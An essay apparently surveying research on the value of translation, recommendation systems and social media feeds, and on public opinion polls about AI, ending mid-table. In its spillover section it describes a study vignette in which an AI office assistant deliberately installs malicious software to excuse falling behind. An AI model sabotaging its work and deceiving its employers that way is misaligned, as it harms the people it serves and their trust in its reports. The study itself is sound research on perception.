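Much translation is of menus, messages and letters from landlords that people would otherwise have puzzled over or ignored, and most of it isn't for trade. A professional who translates 2,500 words a day gets through about 50,000 in a working month, so matching Google Translate's trillion words a month would take about 20 million translators. Nobody would hire that many for this, which is why the benefit is so hard to price.

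Errors matter more in some of these services than in others. Taira and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had native speakers check 400 translations of instructions that hospital staff give patients before sending them home. Overall, 82.5% of the translations kept the meaning, with 94% doing so in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. Translation has improved since. Even then, an Armenian speaker without an interpreter may have been better off with the app than with English, but she may also have gone home with the wrong instructions and no way of knowing.

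### What translators lost

Machine translation has benefited its users but reduced work for human translators. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate quickly after its mobile app appeared in 2010 with parts where they took it up slowly. Translator employment declined where adoption was higher. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. That is a large loss for a profession in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 78,000 translator and interpreter jobs in 2023, though it consists mostly of jobs that were never created rather than layoffs.

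Places where Google Translate is popular may differ from others in ways that also affect translators' jobs. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who studied 695 local labour markets, tried to account for this with an instrumental variable, which limits the analysis to differences in adoption caused by something that should not itself affect those jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. But translators often work for clients in other cities, so a firm in Chicago that stops hiring may hurt a translator in New Mexico. That would blur the comparison between places, and could just as easily make the local estimates too small as too large.

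Other evidence mostly agrees on the direction. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* shows that the number of American translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010. Their pay relative to the average began to fall at about the same time, and their share of employment is now almost 20% below its peak. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* finds that after Google introduced neural translation in 2016, jobs on a large freelancing platform fell considerably in the languages the new system covered. Standardised work fell more than creative work.

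An OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, used online job vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* describes demand in that period as stable, and reports that the share of vacancies for language professionals asking for core AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6% in the EU countries. Part of the disagreement with more worrying findings may arise because vacancy data miss freelance work. If a company stops sending its manuals to a freelancer, the number of advertisements doesn't change. The data also end before the large language models arrived.

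The effect extends beyond translators. In places that relied more on machine translation, demand fell for workers who know Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Frey notes a milder decline in IT and engineering. A receptionist who used to earn a little extra for speaking Spanish may no longer do so.

If a small firm saves $50 by using machine translation instead of hiring a translator, the firm is $50 better off and the translator is $50 worse off, less whatever she earns or enjoys in the freed time. That is closer to a transfer than a gain for society. The clear gains come from the many translations that nobody would have paid for. Of the three technologies, translation is also the most clearly an achievement of machine learning, because learned systems completely replaced hand-written rules. It seems fair to call machine translation a success, though not everyone has benefited.

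### What Netflix would lose

Recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Without the recommender system, people would still watch Netflix and find many of the same programmes, so AI is not responsible for all of that 80%.

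Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how Netflix's recommendations affect what people watch. They used the choices of two million American subscribers among about 7,000 titles to build a model. In it, a title's appeal depends on the viewer's tastes, judged from what they have watched before, and increases if Netflix recommends it. They then replaced the recommendations in the model with simpler ones and recalculated what viewers would choose.

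| How Netflix would choose its recommendations | Change in the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used about ten years ago | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| At random | −16% |

Matrix factorisation is a form of machine learning. It uses past viewing to learn a short list of numbers for each viewer and each film, then recommends the films whose numbers best fit the viewer's. A list of the most popular titles requires only counting. The 12% is therefore the closest estimate in this literature of the marginal value of machine learning in one of its older applications. The 4% is the value of a decade's improvement in it, and both figures are far below 80%.

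The simulation depends on the model, so the researchers tested the model against a real experiment, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to groups of about a million subscribers for five weeks. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did switch to. Zielnicki and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because subscribers who kept getting poor recommendations would stop trusting them. The figures could also be too high, because good editors choosing by hand might do better than the popularity list, the best version without machine learning in the table.

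Recommendations seem to work mainly by finding the right people. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average viewer to whom it does not, and broke down the difference in how likely they are to watch it. About half (51.3%) arose because the first viewer was already more interested in the title, and 41.9% because recommending it influenced her more than it would most people. Simply showing someone the title accounted for the other 6.8%. The benefit was greatest for moderately popular titles, since people hear about hits without a recommendation.

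The later paper reports a randomised experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers. From February to April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender system for one group while everyone else received each improvement as it came out. After 60 days, those receiving the improvements were watching 0.37% more than the other group, or about 13 seconds more in every hour, and had played something on 0.21% more days. They also finished 1.3% more titles, and their viewing was slightly less concentrated on the biggest hits. However, Aridor and colleagues found no sign that the average title suited people better, and the share of titles that people watched for at least half an hour fell slightly. Perhaps the extra titles were ones people would not otherwise have bothered with.

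Almost all the researchers behind these two papers worked for Netflix, and they measured viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say precisely what the recommendations are worth to viewers. They are right to be careful, because a subscriber who finds a series she loves and one who stays up too late with something mediocre look alike in the data. Still, Netflix makes most of its money from subscriptions that people can cancel, so it has some reason to care whether they are glad they watched.

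### Products that their users wish away

The usual measure of benefit can be badly wrong for social media. If a student would need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok for a month, economists take TikTok to be worth $59 to her. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that she may need the money only because everyone else is still on it. Using TikTok then spares her from feeling left out, a problem that TikTok itself creates.

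*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* measured this by asking American college students, with real money at stake, how much they wanted for deactivating their own accounts, and then how much they would want or pay if the other students deactivated theirs too. In an early version of the study, summarized in a research brief, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram. They would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The standard method therefore records a $59 benefit from TikTok, while the fuller accounting shows a $28 loss. The $87 difference is the cost of being left out.

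About three in five TikTok users and nearly half of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. The exact shares changed between drafts. The brief gives 64% and 48%, while Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* quotes 60% and 46% from the 2024 version. The published paper keeps the main result, that the value is positive by the usual measure but negative once the effects on people who leave are included. The users studied were students, who may feel the pressure to stay more than their parents do. They also had to imagine a campus without TikTok, which none of them had seen for years.

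The result casts doubt on the $322 figure for social media, but it has little bearing on search or translation, because people don't use those for fear of being left out.

Experiments in which people leave the platforms suggest smaller harms than the word "trap" does. In a four-week experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2018 American midterm elections, leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 of a standard deviation. They also held less polarised views and knew less about the news. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment around the 2020 election, in which leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation and leaving Instagram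 improved it by 0.04. Either change would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The averages could hide serious harm to a few people, and participants' friends did not leave with them in either experiment.

### How much of the harm comes from the feed

The distinction between a product and the machine learning in it applies to harms as well. People who leave Facebook give up its friends, groups, arguments and advertisements as well as the algorithm that ranks them, so the effects of leaving can't all be attributed to the algorithm. Blaming recommendation for everything wrong with social media is the same mistake as crediting AI with all the value of Google Search.

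A fairer test keeps the platform and changes only the ranking. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 election. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the experiment, so its ordinary algorithm may compare less well with the newest-first feed than the version tested.

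Two papers from 2025 are more worrying. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al.) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al.) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, people who had seen less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but it happened in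 a short time. The experiment also suggests that a recommender system could reduce hostility between parties if its owner wanted it to.

Regulators and courts have looked more at compulsive use than at politics. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive and breaks European law. It cited the highly personalised recommender system, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. TikTok rejected the finding. The next month a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood and blamed their design for damage to her mental health. The verdict concerned one person and the design as a whole, so it does not show how a chronological feed would have affected her. It does make it hard to count social media feeds among the clear benefits of AI.

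Recommendation systems have had very different results in different products. On Netflix, they get people to watch somewhat more and probably save them some tedious browsing, which is a modest benefit if people are glad they watched what they did. In social media feeds, they certainly hold people's attention. Many of those people would pay to be rid of the platform, but nobody yet knows how much of that amount they would pay to remove only the recommendation algorithm.

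## How people rate particular uses of AI

People distinguish between uses of AI when a pollster names them. In August 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults what effect AI would have on society. 21% expected it to be entirely or mostly positive, and 37% entirely or mostly negative. Yet a majority expected AI translation tools to do more good than harm.

Opinion on every type of AI in the poll except translation split roughly evenly between mostly positive, mostly negative and equally both. Autonomous vehicles, customer support chatbots and facial recognition tools received the worst ratings. Even so, if people had judged AI as a whole by averaging their opinions of these products, more than 21% would probably have been positive, so they seem to have had something else in mind as well.

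People may have known that translation is AI and given it little weight, or they may not have thought of it as AI until they learned it from the question about translation tools. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 21% figure also depends on the answer options. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) used similar options in a poll for the Economist and found 16% positive and 47% negative. About three weeks later it let people choose "somewhat positive", and 31% were positive, still well short of a majority, while 46% were negative. A person who likes AI with reservations may choose "somewhat positive" when it is offered, but "equally positive and negative" when the alternative is "mostly positive".

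### Better than a professional

No later poll seems to have repeated the 2023 question about translation. The closest is from spring 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, now and in ten years. Each person judged 15 of 22 tasks, so about 750 people judged each task. The figures below combine the "much" and "somewhat" answers.

| Task | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years |
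|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 45% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 23% | 22% | 40% |
| Recommending content | 31% | 24% | 27% | 35% |
| Diagnosing illness | 22% | 21% | 38% | 31% |
| Customer service | 18% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% | 22% |

Translation ranked first among the 22 tasks. Recommendation did much worse, and its 31% and 27% are too close to tell apart with a sample of this size. The comparison is also odd for recommendation, since few people have ever had a professional choose their films.

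These ratings measure ability, which is different from benefit. People who think AI translates better than a professional may consider that bad news, especially if they are translators. Software that is worse than a doctor at diagnosis can still be useful if it catches some of what the doctor misses, and British respondents seem to have taken this view when researchers asked them about cancer scans.

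### Cancer scans, driverless cars and welfare claims

*How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. In November and December 2022, they surveyed 4,010 adults from a probability sample about 17 uses of AI. Each person read descriptions of nine uses and rated separately how beneficial and how concerning each one was. ChatGPT came out two weeks into the fieldwork, so the answers mostly predate the publicity about it.

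About nine in ten people thought AI was beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer from a scan. Driverless cars worried 72% and autonomous weapons 71%. Benefits outweighed concerns for 10 of the 17 uses, concerns outweighed benefits for five, and the other two were evenly balanced.

People often saw both a benefit and a danger in the same use, which a single question about whether AI does good or harm would not have shown. For cancer detection, 56% worried that doctors would rely too much on the technology, and 47% that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake.

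The institutes deliberately included some routine uses that people may not think of as AI, such as targeted advertising and smart speakers. They did not include search, translation, or film and music recommendations. Targeted advertising is the closest on their list to a recommender system, since both predict what a person will respond to. For targeted adverts on social media, 68% worried that companies would share their personal data with third parties, compared with 57% for smart speakers. Someone could have this worry and still find the adverts useful.

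The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports the second wave, a survey of 3,513 people in October and November 2024. It covered eight uses, six of them from the first survey. It no longer covered advertising, so there is no trend for that use.

For most of the six uses rated in both 2022 and 2024, people saw about as much benefit as before but were more concerned. In 2022, benefits outweighed concerns for all of them except driverless cars. By 2024, this was true only of cancer detection, facial recognition in policing, and judging whether someone will repay a loan. It was no longer true of robotic care assistants or assessing eligibility for welfare benefits.

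The most notable rise in concern was about welfare assessment, from 44% to 59%. The two survey waves used different panels, and the first left out Northern Ireland, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 15-point rise. Only 18% of people in 2024 had heard of this use, so few can have become more worried by experiencing it. People may have been applying a more general unease about AI, or about how the government treats claimants.

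People's ratings of a use also depended on how it might affect them. Facial recognition in policing concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, who were also more worried about false accusations. People on lower incomes tended to see less net benefit across the technologies, even after the researchers controlled for other differences.

Even for the same type of tool, people's answers varied by task. Two-thirds of people (67%) had used a chatbot or similar model to search for answers and recommendations, or were open to doing so, compared with 53% for help with a job application.

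### What two government surveys counted as AI

Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) asked about older applications alongside chatbots in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a report for the British government. Of 1,155 adults who had heard of AI, surveyed in spring 2024, 72% had used predictive text in the past month and 53% had used online recommendation algorithms, compared with 35% for chatbots and 17% for image generators.

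These figures measure use, not approval. A phone offers predictive text whether or not its owner wants it, and a person can't easily open a streaming service without seeing recommendations. But people showed no sign of wanting to avoid recommendations, since 60% expected to use recommendation algorithms at least monthly over the next year. Only 38% expected to use chatbots that often, and 34% expected not to use them at all.

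The government's newer and far larger survey left out most of the older applications. DSIT (2026), Britain's technology ministry, collected answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. In the section on AI, it asked whether people had used five types: chatbots and other text or speech generators, tools that make or edit images and music, voice assistants, workplace systems that act on their own, and robots. DSIT also found that 97% of internet users had looked something up with a search engine, but it counted this as a digital skill.

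When DSIT asked what benefits AI brings to society, the most common answers were easier access to information or advice (47%), more free time (45%) and more efficient workplaces (40%). Only 11% saw no benefits. Respondents who cited easier access to information were more likely thinking of chatbots than search engines, because they had just answered questions about chatbots and image generators. Some may still have been crediting search engines, which have made information easier to find for decades.

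Older people gave different answers. The most common was help in tackling crime among those aged 65 to 74, and better diagnosis and treatment among those aged 75 to 84. More people recognised the risks than the benefits, with 74% worried about inaccurate information, 69% about privacy and security, and 63% about lost jobs.

### The benefits Americans expect

Americans also tend to think of science and medicine when they are hopeful about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll that found optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the same month that found a similar mixture.

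People can believe in the benefits of AI and still distrust the companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies are trying to encourage. Scientific and medical advances were chosen by 71% and making tasks easier by 68%, but 78% chose replacing human workers and 78% chose giving the companies themselves more power. Since 71% and 78% add up to 149%, at least 49% must have chosen both scientific and medical advances and replacing workers. Reminding these people of a benefit would not remove their objection.

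People's general attitude to AI also seems to affect what they think of particular uses. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News found that those who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it to analyse intelligence, though the three uses have little in common apart from the technology.

Politics may be part of that general attitude. In 2023, Democrats were more positive than average about AI's effects and Republicans were more negative. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a person can expect both large benefits and serious risks, but the parties seem to have switched positions.

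### How risk and benefit add up

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much benefits and risks each count in people's judgments of AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", and gave each of 1,100 German adults 15 at random. For each statement, people rated how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers call the overall rating "value" and put all the ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

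People rated medical diagnosis the most useful application of AI, at +32, just ahead of promoting innovation and improving health. They rated deciding about people's deaths the least useful, at −43. On average, they found the scenarios fairly risky (+34.7), neither useful nor useless (−5.2) and somewhat negative (−19.7).

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. Leaving out a constant too small to distinguish from zero, the result was:

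value ≈ −0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

Each extra point of perceived risk is associated with about half a point less value, and each extra point of perceived benefit with about 0.7 points more. For the average scenario, risk contributes −17.5 and benefit −3.7, which add up to −21.2, close to the actual value of −19.7. A scenario's perceived likelihood was not significantly related to its value.

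Under this formula, a use of AI can seem safe and still be rated poorly because it seems useless. People thought AI art that sells for money was among the safest scenarios (−11.2 for risk) but nearly the most useless (−37.6 for benefit). The formula predicts a value of about −21, as bad as for the average scenario, which people found much riskier. The same could apply to software that people barely notice, such as spam filters. The statements did not describe things of that kind, so the ratings in this example are invented. Suppose a woman gives her spam filter −30 for risk and 0 for benefit, because she never thinks about what it does. Its predicted value is +15. If she noticed how much junk it stops and rated its benefit at +60, the predicted value would be +58.

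Together, risk and benefit explain 96.4% of the variation in value between scenarios. That figure is high partly because each scenario's score is an average over more than 200 people, which cancels out most individual disagreement. It is also high because asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90.

People found the riskier scenarios less useful, with a correlation of −0.52, although something can be both risky and useful, as cars are. Psychologists have often found this negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit. One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both by their general feeling about a thing. If that happened here, the formula describes how the answers are related but not how people arrived at them, and telling someone about a benefit might not raise their opinion by as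 much as the formula's 0.7 implies.

### Experts see more benefit

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI experts. Their regressions used each person's average ratings to compare people instead of scenarios, so the weights differ from those above.

| | Public | Experts |
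|---|---|---|
| Average risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Average value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Weight on risk | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight on benefit | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Constant | −3.6 | −10.1 |

Experts found the scenarios less risky and more useful. They also gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, whereas the public gave it about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference in weighting, but it hardly affects the average verdict. If we put the public's ratings into the experts' formula, we get

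−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) ≈ −20.1

which is almost exactly the public's own −19.7. If we put the experts' ratings into the public's formula, we get +0.2, slightly more favourable than the experts' own verdict. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what the risks and benefits are. Perceived benefit matters most. Of the 20 points that separate the public's verdict from +0.2, about 14 come from the experts' higher ratings of benefit and about 6 from their lower ratings of risk.

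The gap between experts and the public doesn't show that the public is overlooking real benefits. The scenarios concern the future, so nobody can yet check who is right, and people who choose to work on AI are likely to think it useful. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and most were German, male and much younger than the public sample. Younger members of the public also saw more benefit and less risk than older ones, so age may explain part of the gap. Even the experts' average rating was slightly negative, though not distinguishable from neutral.

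### Whether naming a use flatters it

Cancer detection and translation get good ratings in these surveys, and driverless cars get bad ones. There is less evidence on recommendation and advertising, but their ratings are mixed at best. A sceptic could argue that much of this pattern comes from the wording of the questions, because "detecting the risk of cancer" names a benefit that few people would object to and "AI" alone does not.

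Some comparisons support the sceptic. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about AI in health care without naming a task, they were divided, whereas nine in ten British adults approved of using AI to detect cancer. Quinnipiac found more negative views of AI in education, where 64% expected more harm than good. "Facial recognition tools" were among the worst-rated items in YouGov's American poll, but in Britain the perceived benefits of facial recognition in policing outweighed the concerns. Country and date could also explain these differences. In the German study, the wording of some items determines the answer, as in "AI improves our health" or "AI is misused by criminals".

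But an attractive description does not guarantee a good rating. The German statement about art called the works "valuable", and people still found the idea useless. In Britain, 63% saw better accessibility as a benefit of driverless cars, but these were still the least popular use in the second wave. Wording also does little to explain the gap between translation tools and customer support chatbots in YouGov's poll, since both names describe a task without implying that the AI does it well.

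Advertising may have the opposite problem. The term "targeted advertising" describes what the software does for the advertiser, not for the viewer. A shop could use much the same method to choose adverts and the products under "you may also like". A pollster could describe that method to a random half of a sample as advertising and to the other half as recommendation. If the second half rated it much higher, the name would be partly responsible for advertising's poor reputation.

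## How chatbots and image generators shape the overall judgement of AI

A pollster who asks whether AI does more good or more harm names no particular use, so people have to think of their own examples. The examples they think of may affect their answers as much as their opinion of each one does.

### The first thing people think of

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 American adults what type of AI comes to mind first, a question it had not asked before. People answered briefly in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. Only 3% mentioned search engines, and 2% each mentioned virtual assistants and social media. There is no category for translation or recommendation.

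In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), chatbots, images and language models together make up 42% of responses. The share who thought of generative AI could be higher, because Pew coded 16% of the answers as "other" and another 8% of people gave none. The "other" answers may include some translation apps and playlists, but probably not many. Pew kept separate categories for driverless cars and schoolwork, though each came to less than 0.5%, or about 25 people. Translation would presumably have had its own category if even that many people had named it. The science-fiction answers include *The Terminator*, so some Americans still think first of fictional machines.

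Even the 3% who named search engines may have meant the AI summaries above the results rather than the ranking of links. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries but only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. For many of them, the summaries may be the generative AI they see most. Because only the summary is labelled as AI, a reader who finds a wrong fact in it and the right answer in a link below has reason to blame AI for the mistake but no reason to credit it for the link.

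### Overall judgement as a weighted average

A simple way to model an overall judgement is to give each use of AI a value, v, from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), and a weight, w, for its salience, which is how readily it comes to mind. If the weights add up to 1, the overall judgement is their weighted average:

J = Σ wᵢvᵢ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose a woman likes search and translation, doesn't care about recommendations, mildly dislikes chatbots and strongly dislikes image generators. The values below are invented. In the last column, the weights are proportional to Pew's shares: 3 for search, 35 for chatbots and language models, 7 for images, and 0 for translation and recommendation.

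| Use | Value | Equal weights | Weights from Pew's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +2 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Translation | +2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Recommendation | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chatbots and language models | −1 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Image generators | −2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| **Overall judgement, J** | | **+0.2** | **about −1** |

(The last column of weights adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

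Her opinion of each use is the same in both cases, but her overall judgement goes from slightly positive to clearly negative. Search and translation together would need about 37% of the weight to bring it back to zero, which is five times the weight of search alone in the last column.

The result depends heavily on the value she gives chatbots. If it were +1 instead of −1, the same weights would produce +0.6, and the salience of chatbots would improve her opinion of AI. Thinking of chatbots first therefore lowers people's opinion of AI only if they also think badly of chatbots, and the evidence on this is mixed. Among Americans who use chatbots, 61% told Pew that chatbots help their productivity and 9% that they hurt it. For creativity, 43% said they help and 22% that they hurt. But half of adults don't use chatbots. Of these, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern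 about their personal information, and 45% gave distrust of the answers.

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyses an August 2024 survey of American adults and finds that users of generative AI expected better effects from AI than non-users did. After adjusting for age, education, income, politics and other characteristics, it finds that users' odds of giving a more negative answer were about 40% lower than non-users'. Using a chatbot may make people more optimistic about AI, or optimists may be more willing to try one.

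People can also find chatbots useful and think they are bad for the world. In Pew's 2026 survey, 31% of adults expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 23% for the better. For society, 40% expected the effect to be for the worse and 16% for the better. A student who likes having a chatbot explain her homework may dislike its effect on her class, so the value she gives chatbots has to include their effects on other people. The value for image generators is even less certain. People in the German study rated AI art as nearly useless, but Pew did not ask respondents how they felt about the images they had mentioned.

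Pew's shares are also only a stand-in for the weights. Each person gave one answer, so the 29% is the share of people who thought of chatbots first, not the weight that a typical person gives them. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may think of a translation app next. Some people also may not average their opinions of different kinds of AI. A person who thinks that a future AI might kill her is unlikely to be reassured by a good spam filter. A direct test would ask people for several examples of AI, their opinion of each, and their overall judgement of AI, and then check whether the examples and opinions predict the overall judgement.

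### When the general feeling comes first

The weighted average is based on the assumption that people form their general opinion of AI from their views of particular uses, but their general opinion may also shape those views. Under the affect heuristic, people see things they dislike as both more dangerous and less useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this in two experiments with students, neither of which involved AI.

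In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. About half had five seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. If people use their general feeling about something as a shortcut, they should rely on it more in a hurry, which would make their ratings of risk and benefit more negatively correlated. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, as the theory predicts.

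This evidence is fairly weak. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the correlation for any one item is very imprecise. When Finucane and colleagues correlated each student's own ratings across the items, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline statistical significance. The group without time pressure also answered quickly, averaging about 5.5 seconds per rating, compared with 4.4 for the hurried group. For mobile phones, the item most like an everyday digital product, the correlation was slightly stronger without time pressure.

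The other experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. In it, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Different students read different versions of the passages, each describing only the risks or only the benefits as either high or low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage was about safety.

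Many students did not react this way. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and otherwise stayed the same. Students who read that nuclear power or food preservatives had few benefits did not, on average, then rate them as riskier. No group read an unrelated passage, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice.

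If the heuristic applies to AI, someone who dislikes AI because of chatbots might find her translation app less useful, or more likely to leak her letters, once she thinks of it as AI. But a general feeling can't fully determine people's views of particular uses, because Americans who were gloomy about AI as a whole still expected translation tools to do more good than harm. The heuristic also makes the weighted average harder to test. If people's values for particular uses partly reflect their overall feeling, the values and the feeling will agree in a survey whichever came first.

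### From one AI system to the rest

Spillover happens when people apply their opinion of one AI system to others. It can happen without a general feeling about AI. For example, a person who reads that one AI system for administering benefits makes mistakes might reasonably suspect that another does too.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, for the second group, a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

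Two similar experiments, one with a sample matched to the American population and one with people from the technology field, produced nearly the same gap, about 0.35 of a standard deviation in all three. If we picked one person at random from each group, then about 60% of the time the one who had read about the algorithm would be more pessimistic.

A larger experiment with 502 people found a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. Participants who scored high on its 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from the algorithm's failure about as much as those who scored low. The gap seemed to depend on how alike people thought algorithms were. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this job at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors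 and had very little in common. These participants expected an algorithm and a person to be about equally likely to fail (4.64 and 4.45). The gap also disappeared in a further experiment when a person made the final decision with the algorithm's help.

These experiments had no control group that read about no failure, so they show that people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's, but not how much either mistake lowered expectations. Arkansas and Kentucky were also using their systems for the same job, so suspecting both is a much smaller leap than suspecting a spam filter because a chatbot gave a wrong answer.

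*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one assistant's bad behaviour affects how people judge assistants of the same kind in general. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work or, in a neutral version, downloaded ordinary software and did its job. In the experiment with 720 people, the AI was a "chatbot assistant", and participants rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.74 after the neutral story and 3.93 after the bad one. Ratings of human assistants rose from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

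The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally. Reading about one AI's misbehaviour raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation. Reading about one human's misbehaviour hardly changed the rating for humans, which went from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how much people changed their minds. Even after reading about the bad AI, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. People have met thousands of humans, so it makes sense that a story about one more should affect their opinion less.

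*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a later study in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, they became less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated. Chatbots may be especially likely to have this effect because they sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures at such tasks and from its successes at tasks that humans find hard. An impressive chatbot could similarly raise people's expectations of AI.

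Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues tested whether a bad chatbot lowers people's opinion of search engines or translation apps. If it does, the effect should be strongest among people who know that these products use AI. Someone who doesn't know that her translation app uses AI has no reason to trust it less after reading that a chatbot invented a court case.

### How opinion has changed since 2021

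Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, 18–29 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65+ |
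|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% | 45% |
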